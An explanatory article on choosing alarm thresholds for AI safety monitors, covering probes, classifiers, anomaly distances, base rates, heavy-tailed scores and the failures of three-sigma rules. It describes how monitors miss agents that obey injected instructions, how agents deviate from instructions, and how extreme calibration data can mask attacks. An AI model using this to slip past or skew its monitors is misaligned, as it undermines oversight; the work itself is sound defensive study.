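# Setting alarm thresholds for AI safety detectors when scores are heavy tailed and shifting

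## What does a detector's threshold decide, and how are false alarms counted?

A safety detector is a program that scores the inputs, outputs or internal states of an AI system for danger and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Companies that run large language models use these detectors, also called monitors, to stop people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. They also use them to block an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software) before it deletes the wrong files. An alarm may cut off a reply, send the conversation to a slower, more accurate detector or a human reviewer, or only add a line to a log.

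Training a detector and setting its threshold are separate jobs. Training should give harmful cases higher scores than benign ones, where "benign" means anything other than the harm the detector is meant to catch. The two groups' scores nearly always overlap, so whatever threshold the operator sets, the detector will stop some benign cases, miss some harmful ones, or both.

### Where the scores come from

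Many detectors are language models. Developers fine-tune a small model on labelled conversations to give each text a numerical score for harmfulness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the AI company Anthropic made from its model Claude Haiku 4.5. It guards a larger model against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier scores the user's prompt first. As the reply appears, it scores each new batch of tokens (words or fragments of words) together with the conversation so far, because a passage about "food flavorings" can look innocent without the user's earlier request for code words.

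An activation probe doesn't need a second language model. It is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for every token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version. The probe multiplies each token's activations by learned weights to get one score per token, averages the scores, adds a constant and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the final number exceeds the threshold τ, the system can intervene. Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt, so some of the paper's probes use the highest token score instead. Google has since put probes informed by this work into Gemini.

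Probes are attractive because they need little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Their finished system therefore uses a probe to score every exchange and sends only the small share that passes a first threshold to the text classifier. A second threshold, applied to a weighted sum of both scores, determines whether the reply continues.

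Text classifiers and probes both need examples of harm to learn from. The third kind of detector needs only examples of normal behaviour, and scores a new case by how far its activations lie from them. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, computed the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of a model's activations on trusted data, and then the Mahalanobis distance of each new activation vector h:

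d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

The covariance matrix describes how much normal activations vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. Dividing by it makes a departure count for more in directions where normal activations vary less. Johnston and colleagues tested this and other anomaly scores on models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained names from one list and by a faulty rule when it contained names from another. On some tasks the scores separated the two modes well, but no detector worked across all models and tasks. *TrajGuard* (2026) uses the same distance to detect jailbreaks as the model generates its reply, but measures it from both a benign and a malicious region, so it loses the advantage of needing no harmful examples.

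The three kinds of score have different scales. A probe's output may have a maximum of 1, while a Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit, and retraining a classifier can change what a score of 0.9 means. To know how often a threshold of 0.9 will raise false alarms, an operator has to look at the scores of ordinary cases.

### From a score to an alarm

A threshold's false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm. Its detection rate, which many papers call the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of harmful cases that raise one. Raising the threshold can only lower both rates or leave them unchanged, so an operator who raises it to reduce false alarms may miss more harmful cases.

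The usual procedure starts from a false-positive budget α, say 1%, and a calibration set, which is a collection of benign cases that the developers held out from training. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the threshold as

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C})

where s(x) is the score of case x, C is the calibration set and Q₁₋α is the quantile, the value that a share α of the scores exceed. With 1,000 benign scores and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the score that ten of them exceed. Operators often want several thresholds on one score. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives the example of a policy that blocks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, alerts at 1% and escalates at 10%.

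A false-positive rate depends on which benign cases it is measured on. Anthropic's first generation of text classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in the exam collection MMLU and 26.05% of those in the harder collection GPQA, with no change to the detector. A chemist and a novelist who use the same chatbot can therefore experience very different false-positive rates, and an average over all users will hide the difference.

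Research papers often summarize a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful case outscores a random benign one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would stop a third of all benign traffic, it can be high even when the detector fails at a low false-positive rate. For example, if every harmful case scored higher than 92% of benign cases and lower than the other 8%, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate would sit above every harmful case and detect none of them.

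In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes on agents that had just received a tool result with malicious instructions planted in it. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance for a 5% budget, detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to obey the instructions. Part of the gap arose because the AUROC compared single attempts, while the threshold applied to the highest score among up to ten attempts at the same task. In another, exploratory experiment, choosing by AUROC would have meant picking the worse alarm at the 10% budget, because a change to the training objective lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the detection rate from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms.

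### Rare harm and the flag rate

Outside the laboratory nobody has labelled the traffic, and what an operator can observe directly is the flag rate, the share of all cases, benign and harmful together, that raise an alarm. If π is the share of traffic that is harmful, then

flag rate = π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate.

The flag rate differs from the false-positive rate by π × (detection rate − false-positive rate), which is at most π. If one case in ten thousand is harmful (π = 0.0001), the two rates differ by at most 0.01 percentage points. The false-positive rate also cannot exceed the flag rate divided by 1 − π. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, so its false-positive rate on that traffic can hardly have been higher than that.

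When harmful exchanges are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-positive rate is low. Suppose a service has a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector has a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The detector catches 90 of the harmful exchanges and also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign ones. Of the roughly 1,090 alarms, 90 are real, or about 8%. This share is called precision, and it equals π (the share of exchanges that are harmful) × detection rate divided by the flag rate. The table below repeats the calculation for other false-positive rates. It holds detection at 90% throughout, which overstates performance in the lower rows, because a real detector loses some detection each time the threshold goes up.

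| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Flag rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1.009% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.109% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.019% | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 0.010% | 90% |

The last two rows also show when the shortcut fails. Once the false-positive rate falls to about π, real alarms make up much of the flag rate, so the flag rate no longer estimates the false-positive rate well, even though π is tiny.

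Psychologists call ignoring how common harmful cases are the base-rate fallacy, and some recent tests of AI monitors take this rate into account. *StepShield* (2026) concerns agents that depart from their instructions. Its best monitor, a language model acting as judge, had a detection rate of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. Because 8.1% of the test cases were harmful, 60% of its alarms were real. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) computes this share of real alarms, called precision, assuming that 8% of cases are harmful. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, computes it for assumed rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

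These assumptions may be generous. Cisco, which sells detectors for AI traffic, says attacks are usually less than 0.1% of that traffic. If one case in ten thousand were harmful, about one in 590 alarms from the judge in *StepShield* would be correct. Nobody knows π precisely for most harms. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that conversations showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are extremely rare, and that small differences in how it measures them can change the reported numbers significantly.

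The false-positive rate is the share of safe runs that trigger an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors fell on safe runs, and calls this a high false-positive rate, but the figure is one minus precision. Dividing the same false alarms by the number of safe runs would give the false-positive rate, which could be 20% or 0.2% depending on how many safe runs there were. In the million-exchange example, the false-positive rate is 0.1% and 92% of alarms are false.

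Reviewers care about precision because when it is low, they spend more of their time on false alarms, but it is a poor target for setting a threshold. It changes whenever attackers become more or less active, even if the detector and the ordinary users stay the same. Berlin argues for fixing the false-positive rate instead, because benign traffic is plentiful and comparatively stable, while new attacks are hard to collect and label.

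### The alarm unit

Every rate so far has been a share of "cases", and a case could be a token, a message, a conversation or a whole task. This alarm unit changes the numbers enormously. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, take a whole output sequence as the unit. Their monitor checks the sequence step by step, where a step may be a token, a line of reasoning or a full response, and one crossing of the threshold at any step counts as an alarm for the sequence. (Their score is a probability of safety, so in their notation the alarm comes when it drops below the threshold.)

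A long harmless task gives such a monitor many chances to be wrong. Suppose a benign task offers n independent chances, each with probability p of a false alarm. The task escapes only if all n stay silent, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so its false-alarm rate is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Gao calculates that a step-level rate of 5% gives a task-level rate of 22.6% with five chances, 40.1% with ten and 64.2% with twenty.

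Steps in the same task are seldom independent. A task about network security may look suspicious throughout, while another may never look suspicious. If each of a task's n steps has a false alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm in the task can be anywhere from p to the smaller of 1 and np, depending on how the steps are related. It equals p if either every step in a task raises a false alarm or none does, and np if no task ever has more than one false alarm. For ten steps at 5% each, the range is 5% to 50%. The true rate will usually be below the 40% expected under independence, because steps in the same task tend to resemble each other, but testing steps individually cannot show how far below, however many are tested.

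An operator can control the false-positive rate per task in two ways. The first is to divide the target rate α equally among the task's n steps. A false-positive rate of α/n at each step keeps the task-level rate at or below α, however the steps depend on one another. For a 5% target over ten steps, that means 0.5% per step, only slightly below the 0.51% allowed if the steps were independent. The second is to give each task the highest score that any of its steps received and set the threshold on those maxima. The calibration data then reflect any dependence between steps, so the operator doesn't need to model it, but a task with 200 steps supplies one calibration score instead of 200. Harmful tasks also have several chances to trigger the alarm, so the detection rate must be measured per task too.

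Designers can also make the score at each step less erratic. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, one flag blocks everything that follows, so a single token with an unusually high score could end a harmless reply. To reduce this risk, they train the probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens and use a running average in operation.

In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's riskier tool calls, such as shell commands and web requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier had a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real calls by employees. If the errors were independent, a session with 100 checked calls would have a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block. Anthropic acknowledges that 0.4% "sounds small" but says it would be a serious problem if each false alarm ended a long session. So when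 a call is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way, and the system stops to consult the user after three denials in a row or 20 in total.

For the same product, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that roughly 10% of session transcripts at one customer, the software company Gusto, contained a denial. This is a flag rate per session and includes correct denials, so comparing it with the 0.4% would require knowing how many calls a session held and how many of the denials were mistakes.

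### Four rules, and two reasons they can fail

After choosing a unit for counting false alarms and a budget for them, an operator still has to set a threshold from a finite set of benign scores. There are four common ways to do this.

- The sigma rule puts the threshold at the mean benign score plus a fixed number of standard deviations, often three.
- A quantile threshold is the calibration score that the chosen share of benign calibration scores exceed, as in the formula above.
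- A conformal threshold adds a small-sample correction to the quantile, and bounds the average false-positive rate provided that calibration cases and future benign cases are exchangeable, meaning that one could reorder them without changing their joint distribution.
- Extreme value theory fits a curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the scores above some high cut-off and extends it to estimate thresholds for alarms rarer than any in the data.

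All four rely only on benign scores and run into difficulty if the scores shift or have heavy tails. Scores shift when the cases in use differ from those in the calibration set. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on a curated collection of instructions. When they applied these thresholds to prompts from real chatbot users, one detector wrongly flagged 23.6% of the prompts.

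A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential. If the tail is exponential, and 1% of benign scores exceed 10 and 0.1% exceed 15, then 0.01% exceed 20, and the share keeps falling tenfold with every five points. Under a power law, the standard example of a heavy tail, the score may have to double for each tenfold drop, so that 1% of scores exceed 10, 0.1% exceed 20, and 0.01% exceed 40. The highest score in a calibration set is then a poor guide to how high the next harmless case might score. Some detector scores cannot have heavy tails because they have a maximum. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) shows one toxicity classifier's scores piling up just below their maximum of 1.

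## Are the scores of safety detectors really heavy tailed?

Few people have checked whether detector scores are heavy tailed. The most detailed study, on a toxicity classifier, seemed to show very heavy tails until its author changed the scale of the scores. Better evidence shows that detector scores depart from a bell curve in other ways, such as being lopsided, piling up at the ends of their scale, or taking only a few values.

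### The tail index

The tail index, ξ (xi), measures how quickly extreme values become rare. It is a parameter of the generalized Pareto distribution, so fitting that distribution to the highest scores, those above a chosen cut-off, estimates ξ. The cut-off only marks where the tail begins and is usually well below the alarm threshold.

- A negative ξ means that the tail has an upper limit. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have ξ = −1: 1% exceed 0.99 and 0.1% exceed 0.999, so the distance to the maximum shrinks tenfold each time.
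- An exponential tail, such as one that thins out tenfold with every five points, has ξ = 0.
- A positive ξ means a power law. The share of scores above s falls in proportion to s^(−1/ξ), so the score grows by a factor of 10^ξ for each tenfold drop. If the score doubles each time, ξ is about 0.30, because 10^0.30 is about 2.

From ξ = 0.5 upwards the variance is infinite, and from ξ = 1 the mean is infinite too.

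The normal distribution and the lognormal (the distribution of a variable whose logarithm is normal) both have ξ = 0, although the normal's tail is lighter than an exponential and the lognormal's is heavier. An estimate near zero is therefore evidence against a power law, but it doesn't rule out other heavy tails. Estimates from real samples can also differ systematically from the theoretical value. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) notes that normal data approach the limit so slowly that a fit in practice gives a negative ξ.

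### Skew, saturation and coarse scores

A distribution is skewed if it stretches further on one side than the other, which is different from having a heavy tail. The exponential distribution is strongly skewed but has ξ = 0, while Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is symmetric but has ξ = 1/3.

Saturation happens because many classifiers compute a number without limits, called a logit, and squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1. Logits of 6 and 9 become 0.9975 and 0.9999. The transformation

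logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

undoes the squeeze. It keeps the scores in the same order, so the case that marks the top 1% on one scale also marks it on the other. But it can't restore differences that rounding has already erased.

Some detectors produce only a few distinct scores, especially language models that state their confidence as a number. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) asked the model QwQ-32B to classify texts as safe or unsafe and give its confidence from 0 to 100. With a false-positive rate of at most 1%, these stated scores detected on average 10.0% of unsafe texts, and none on five of the nine test sets. When the researchers instead used the probability that the same model assigned to its classification word, average detection rose to 30.6%. The two kinds of score had an average correlation above 0.8, so they ranked most texts similarly, and the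 stated scores probably detected less because of ties. If 3% of benign texts share the highest score, raising an alarm at that score would exceed the 1% limit, so the detector can't flag any text. Gao raises an alarm only when a score strictly exceeds the threshold, so ties may keep the false-positive rate below the limit but never push it above.

### A heavy tail that depended on the scale

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Luca Zhou asked whether ξ could distinguish language models with the same average toxicity. Four open-weight models each completed 30,000 prompts, and the classifier Detoxify estimated the probability that each completion was toxic. Zhou fitted the tail of these raw probabilities, then the tail of their logits. The p-values below come from the Anderson–Darling test, which measures how far the scores depart from the fitted curve. A p-value under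 0.05 counts as a bad fit.

| Model | ξ, top 5% of raw scores | p | ξ, top 1% of logits | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.080 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.020 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.004 | −0.10 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.21 | 0.002 | −0.18 | 0.25 |

The raw estimates cannot describe the true tail, because scores with a maximum of 1 cannot have a power-law tail or an infinite mean. The curve also fitted badly for three of the four models. For Mistral-Nemo, the estimate fell from 1.21 to −1.01 when Zhou used only the top 1% of raw scores. Of those scores, 14% were above 0.9. A fictional death threat, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument all scored between 0.995 and 0.998. On the logit scale, the curve fitted all four models and the apparent power law disappeared, so Zhou concluded that the heavy tail was an artefact of the bounded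 scale.

The raw estimates probably came out near 1 because of how logits relate to odds. Adding a fixed amount to a logit multiplies the odds, s/(1 − s), by a fixed factor, so an exponential tail in the logits is a power law in the odds. Small scores are almost equal to their odds, and Detoxify's average score in Zhou's pilot was only about 0.003, so the raw scores would climb like a power law over most of their range and flatten only near 1. Quantile and conformal thresholds depend on the order of the scores, so they are the same on either scale, but a sigma rule or a fitted tail can give a different threshold.

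The logit estimates are uncertain. The top 1% of 30,000 completions is about 300 scores, fewer than the 500 Zhou had set as the minimum for comparing models. Zhou also chose the 1% cut-off after seeing that it was the only one at which all four fits passed. The 95% interval for Qwen runs from −0.13 to 0.11, so the tail could still follow a mild power law. The scores also include both toxic and harmless completions, but an alarm threshold depends only on the tail of the harmless ones.

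Zhou's checks are as useful as the estimates. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to Qwen's input seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts there was almost no difference (0.907 and 0.916). The pilot had only 100 scores above its cut-off, but every pilot estimate passed the goodness-of-fit test, so only the rule on sample size would have prevented the mistake.

Another false result appeared after the change to logits. With the top 3% of scores, the estimates for Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 and their confidence intervals didn't overlap. But Qwen's estimate changed too much when Zhou moved the cut-off to the top 5% or the top 1%, so the stability rule excluded the pair. In the final comparison, the models in five of the six pairs differed too much in average toxicity, or in the average of their worst tenth, to compare their tails meaningfully. The remaining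 pair differed by 0.095, just under Zhou's minimum of 0.10. In simulations, the procedure detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time, so the study doesn't show that the models' tails are alike.

Zhou then scored the same completions by how improbable their words were under another language model, a measure with no upper limit. The generalized Pareto curve did not fit the scores for any of the models at any of three cut-offs. The highest-scoring completions were a different kind of text from the rest, such as fragments of code and website boilerplate. A safety detector's benign traffic is likely to be a similar mixture, so one smooth curve may not describe the tail of its scores either.

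Earlier tail estimates were for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if a reward model's errors are heavy tailed, training can drive the reward arbitrarily high with almost no penalty for changing the language model. They examined the reward models Pythia-1.4B and Starling-7B and concluded that both had light tails. Their methods included Hill's estimator, which assumes a positive ξ and so cannot by itself identify an exponential or bounded tail.

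### Maxima and distances

Many probes give a prompt the score of its highest-scoring token. Suppose that token scores are independent and that the share above a given score falls tenfold for every five points. Then a prompt with ten times as many tokens will typically have a maximum five points higher. For prompts of a fixed length, the maxima roughly follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the right than on the left. Normally distributed token scores also give roughly this shape. Taking the maximum doesn't create a power law, because the highest of n scores is at most n times as likely as a single score to exceed any given level. If the scores of single tokens have an exponential tail, so does their maximum.

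Kramár and colleagues measured how taking maxima affects error rates on very long prompts, with thresholds they had chosen on short ones. A linear probe wrongly flagged 0.5% of long benign prompts when it averaged its token scores, and 13.55% when it used the highest value of a running average instead. For an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, the rate rose from 0.0% to 43.97% when they replaced the weighted average with maxima. However, the two averaging probes missed 99% and 88% of the attacks hidden in long prompts, while the versions with maxima missed under 2%. A compromise that averages scores within windows of ten tokens and then takes the highest average flagged 1.23% of the long benign prompts and missed 3.03% of the attacks.

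A single word can produce a high maximum score. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) attributes false positives on benign exchanges to probes that put too much weight on isolated, risky-sounding keywords.

Distance scores have a different source of skew. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up squared deviations, which are never negative. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that if the activations are normal, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension. That distribution has an exponential tail, and its skewness (zero for a symmetrical distribution) is √(8/p) for p dimensions. The skewness falls from 1.41 with four dimensions to 0.04 with 4,096, which is almost symmetrical. Adding up thousands of squares therefore produces little skew unless the dimensions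 tend to move together in a way the distance doesn't correct for.

Some detectors ignore correlations between dimensions at one stage. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) compute a distance at each layer by dividing every dimension by its own standard deviation. If correlations made 4,096 dimensions behave like 20 independent ones, the squared distance would have a skewness of 0.63. They take the square root, which reduces the skew, and allow for correlations only when they combine the layers.

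The activations may not be normal. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the lengths of image classifiers' activation vectors varied far more than they would under a normal distribution. For two models, plots of the activations in three directions showed much heavier tails than the normal distribution's. A third model's activations were close to normal, and the Mahalanobis distance worked better on it. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector missed 31.3% of unfamiliar images with this model and 58.2% with one of the other two. Rescaling every activation vector to the same length brought the heavier-tailed models' activations closer to normal. But these plots show activations, not the final scores, and a tail heavier than the normal distribution's can still be exponential.

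Hardly any published work measures the benign tail for activation probes on language models. Papers seldom include a quantile plot of benign scores or report their kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values contribute to the spread. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate and calibration curves, which compare predicted probabilities with how often the predictions were right, but neither shows how far apart the highest benign scores are. Even if papers reported kurtosis, it wouldn't reliably show how heavy the tail is, because for a power law with ξ of 0.25 or more the true kurtosis is infinite and the sample value depends mostly on a few extreme cases.

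### Detectors that reason before they score

Developers increasingly let a detector write out its reasoning before it classifies a text. Chegini and colleagues found that this usually raises accuracy but lowers the detection rate at strict false-positive limits. In a Llama-3-8B model they fine-tuned as a safety detector, reasoning raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but cut the share of unsafe texts detected at a 1% false-positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%.

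The cause was saturation at both ends of the scale. Without reasoning, many scores lay between 0.3 and 0.7, including those of many misclassified texts. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, and misclassified texts had scores as extreme as those of correctly classified ones. In one example, a user wanted a script for a 60-second video about making money with AI tools. The detector initially gave a 9% probability that this was unsafe, but the probability rose to 99% after its reasoning moved on to scams and get-rich-quick schemes. If more than 1% of benign texts get scores close to 1, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate must also be close to 1, above the scores of many harmful texts.

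Chegini and colleagues also plotted the logits of another model's scores and judged from the shape of the distributions that the tails were heavier with reasoning than without. They did not estimate ξ, so the plots show a wider spread of benign scores but do not establish a power law.

Reasoning sometimes improves detection. On CovidQA, where the task is to spot answers that a source document doesn't support, QwQ-32B detected 70.6% of those answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, at the same 1% limit. At its default threshold, it wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers, an unusually low rate. Across six such test sets, detection was 39.2% with reasoning, 51.8% without and 58.0% when the scores from the two modes were averaged.

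### Checking a tail

An operator can start checking the tail of a detector's benign scores with a quantile plot, which sets the sorted scores against the values that a fitted curve predicts. If the curve fits, the points follow a straight diagonal. If they bend upwards at the high end, the real tail is heavier than the fitted one. Saturated scores make the points flatten out below the line, and coarse scores make them form steps. When the scores are probabilities, Zhou recommends working on the logit scale.

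Next, the operator can refit ξ at several cut-offs. If a generalized Pareto distribution holds above one cut-off, it holds with the same ξ above every higher one, so the estimates should agree within their margins of error. Belzile and Davison warn that plots of these estimates are hard to read, because the samples overlap, and that a stable ξ doesn't guarantee a good fit. A goodness-of-fit test such as Anderson–Darling gives some evidence about the fit, but its standard version assumes that scores are unrounded and cases are independent, and several messages from one conversation aren't independent.

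The number of scores above the cut-off limits how much any of these checks can show. With n scores above it, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n for large n. If ξ is near zero, 100 scores give a 95% interval of roughly ±0.20, and 1,600 give ±0.05. An operator who fits the top 5% of scores from 1,000 benign conversations has 50 scores and an interval of about ±0.28, which is too wide to tell a bounded tail from a moderately heavy one.

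Uncertainty about ξ doesn't always make the alarm threshold uncertain. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 ways of choosing the cut-off, found none entirely satisfactory, and tried most of them on 139 summers of rainfall in Padua. Among the methods that fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, the estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but the estimates of the daily rainfall to expect once in a hundred years ranged only from 108 to 125 millimetres. An operator can likewise compare the alarm thresholds that different cut-offs imply, since these matter more than ξ itself. The Padua rainfall estimates agree partly because the record is long enough for a once-in-a-hundred-years level to lie within the range of the data. For events much rarer than any in the sample, the same differences in ξ would make the estimates differ more.

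## What goes wrong when the threshold is the mean plus three standard deviations?

The sigma rule computes the threshold from two numbers, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the benign calibration scores:

τ = μ + kσ

The threshold is usually set k = 3 standard deviations above the mean. If benign scores follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, 0.135% of them exceed it, or 1,350 in a million. (The familiar 99.7% is the share within three standard deviations on either side of the mean, and half of the rest lies above.) An operator who wants a different false-positive rate can look up the matching k, which is 2.33 for 1% and 3.72 for 0.01%.

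The rule's main attraction is that it needs little data. An operator would need about 740 benign scores to expect even one in the top 0.135%. If the scores are normal, however, 100 are enough for a rough estimate of the threshold. With n calibration scores, the standard error of a threshold set k standard deviations above the mean is about σ√((1 + k²/2)/n), or 0.23σ for k = 3 and n = 100. A threshold that is too high by that amount would give a false-positive rate of 0.06% instead of 0.135%, and one that is too low by the same amount would give 0.28%.

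The mean and standard deviation are also easy to update as scores arrive, without storing old ones. *TERM* (2026) uses running estimates of both to compute one of the six jailbreak signals it compares, a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds its mean. But it sets the alarm threshold from the highest scores of benign sequences, not from a fixed number of standard deviations.

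### The false-positive rate for other shapes

If scores are normally distributed, 0.135% of them exceed the mean plus three standard deviations, but other distributions give very different rates. An exponential distribution with a mean of 1 also has a standard deviation of 1, so the threshold is 4, and 1.8% of scores (e⁻⁴) exceed it. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √3, so the threshold is 5.20, and 0.69% of scores exceed it.

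| Shape of benign scores | Above 2σ | Above 3σ | Above 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.3% | 0.135% | 0.00003% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.0% | 0.69% | 0.16% |
| Exponential | 5.0% | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| Even spread between 0 and 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At three standard deviations, skew raises the false alarm rate more than a heavy tail does. The exponential produces nearly three times as many false alarms as the t distribution, although only the t distribution has a power-law tail. At two standard deviations, the t distribution produces slightly fewer false alarms than the normal. It produces more than the exponential only beyond about six standard deviations, and at ten its rate is 0.021%, compared with 0.0017% for the exponential.

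Raising k therefore helps much less than the normal distribution suggests. Going from three to five standard deviations would cut false alarms almost five thousandfold if scores were normal, but with the t distribution it cuts them only about fourfold. The false alarm rate at five standard deviations is then more than 5,000 times what the operator expects.

### What the rule can promise without knowing the shape

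One guarantee holds for every distribution with a finite variance. Cantelli's inequality says that the share of scores at least k standard deviations above the mean is at most

1 / (1 + k²).

For any positive number u, a score s that is at least kσ above the mean μ satisfies (s − μ + u)² ≥ (kσ + u)². The average of (s − μ + u)² over all scores is σ² + u². By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches c times its average at most 1/c of the time), the share of scores at least kσ above the mean is therefore at most (σ² + u²)/(kσ + u)². This bound is smallest when u = σ/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²).

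For a threshold three standard deviations above the mean, Cantelli's inequality allows a false-positive rate of up to 10%, which is 74 times the rate for normally distributed scores. To guarantee a rate of at most 1%, an operator needs a threshold about 10 standard deviations above the mean, and for 0.1%, about 32. If the tail index is 0.5 or more, the variance is infinite and the inequality gives no bound. The sample standard deviation then tends to keep growing as more scores come in, which raises the threshold.

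A saturated detector can reach this bound. Suppose a detector gives 90.1% of benign cases a score of 0 and the other 9.9% a score of 1, the highest possible. The mean is 0.099 and the standard deviation is 0.299, so the three-sigma threshold is 0.995 and every benign case that scores 1 raises a false alarm. If the share of benign cases at 1 rises to 10.1%, the threshold rises to 1.005, which no score can reach, so the detector can never raise an alarm. The reasoning detectors that Chegini and colleagues tested come fairly close to this pattern.

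With real scores, the number of standard deviations needed to flag a given share of data can be far from both the figure for a normal distribution and the worst case. In astronomy, *Sensitivity Limits and Operational Threshold Calibration for DINOv2-based Gravitational-Wave Glitch Characterization* (2026) scored 188,142 segments of data from the LIGO observatory using the image model DINOv2. Low similarity scores were suspicious, so the equivalent threshold is the mean minus k standard deviations. The mean was 0.9953, the standard deviation was 0.0031, and the lowest score, 0.867, was 41 standard deviations below the mean. Flagging 0.01% of segments required a k of about 23.9, compared with 3.72 for a normal distribution and 100 for the worst case under Cantelli's inequality.

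The paper calls a k of 23.9 unphysical and recommends empirical quantiles instead. An operator could still use 23.9, but the only way to find that number was to look at where the scores lay. A sigma rule with k chosen from the data is a quantile threshold expressed in standard deviations, so it needs as much data as any other quantile threshold.

### When the threshold is too high

The mean and standard deviation are sensitive to extreme scores. Suppose 990 of 1,000 benign calibration scores are roughly normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other ten are all 50. Those ten raise the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 5.07, so the three-sigma threshold rises from 3 to 15.7. A harmful case that scores 10 is far above all ordinary traffic but raises no alarm, an effect statisticians call masking. Benign outliers like those ten still exceed the threshold, so the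 false-positive rate is 1%, more than seven times the intended rate.

In a small sample, masking can hide every outlier. None of n scores can be more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations above their mean. For ten scores the limit is 2.85, so a three-sigma rule applied to those scores cannot flag any of them, however extreme. Anyone who can add a few extreme examples to the calibration data can exploit the same weakness to raise the threshold.

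When scores have a maximum, the threshold can end up above it. If a detector's scores run from 0 to 1 and the benign ones have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold is 1.2. No score can reach it, so the false-positive and detection rates are both zero. An operator who tracks only false alarms might think the detector is working well. On this scale, a three-sigma alarm is possible only if the standard deviation is below (1 − μ)/3, where μ is the mean. For a mean of 0.3, that limit is 0.23.

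### The same detector on two scales

Switching from raw scores to logits can change which cases a three-sigma rule flags. Suppose benign scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The three-sigma threshold is then 1.37, which no score can exceed. The logits of the same scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.81, so the threshold is 5.44. This is equivalent to a raw score of 0.9957, which 0.43% of benign cases exceed. A threshold set so that 1% of benign cases exceed it flags the same cases on both scales, because it is 0.99 for raw scores and 4.60, the logit of 0.99, for logits.

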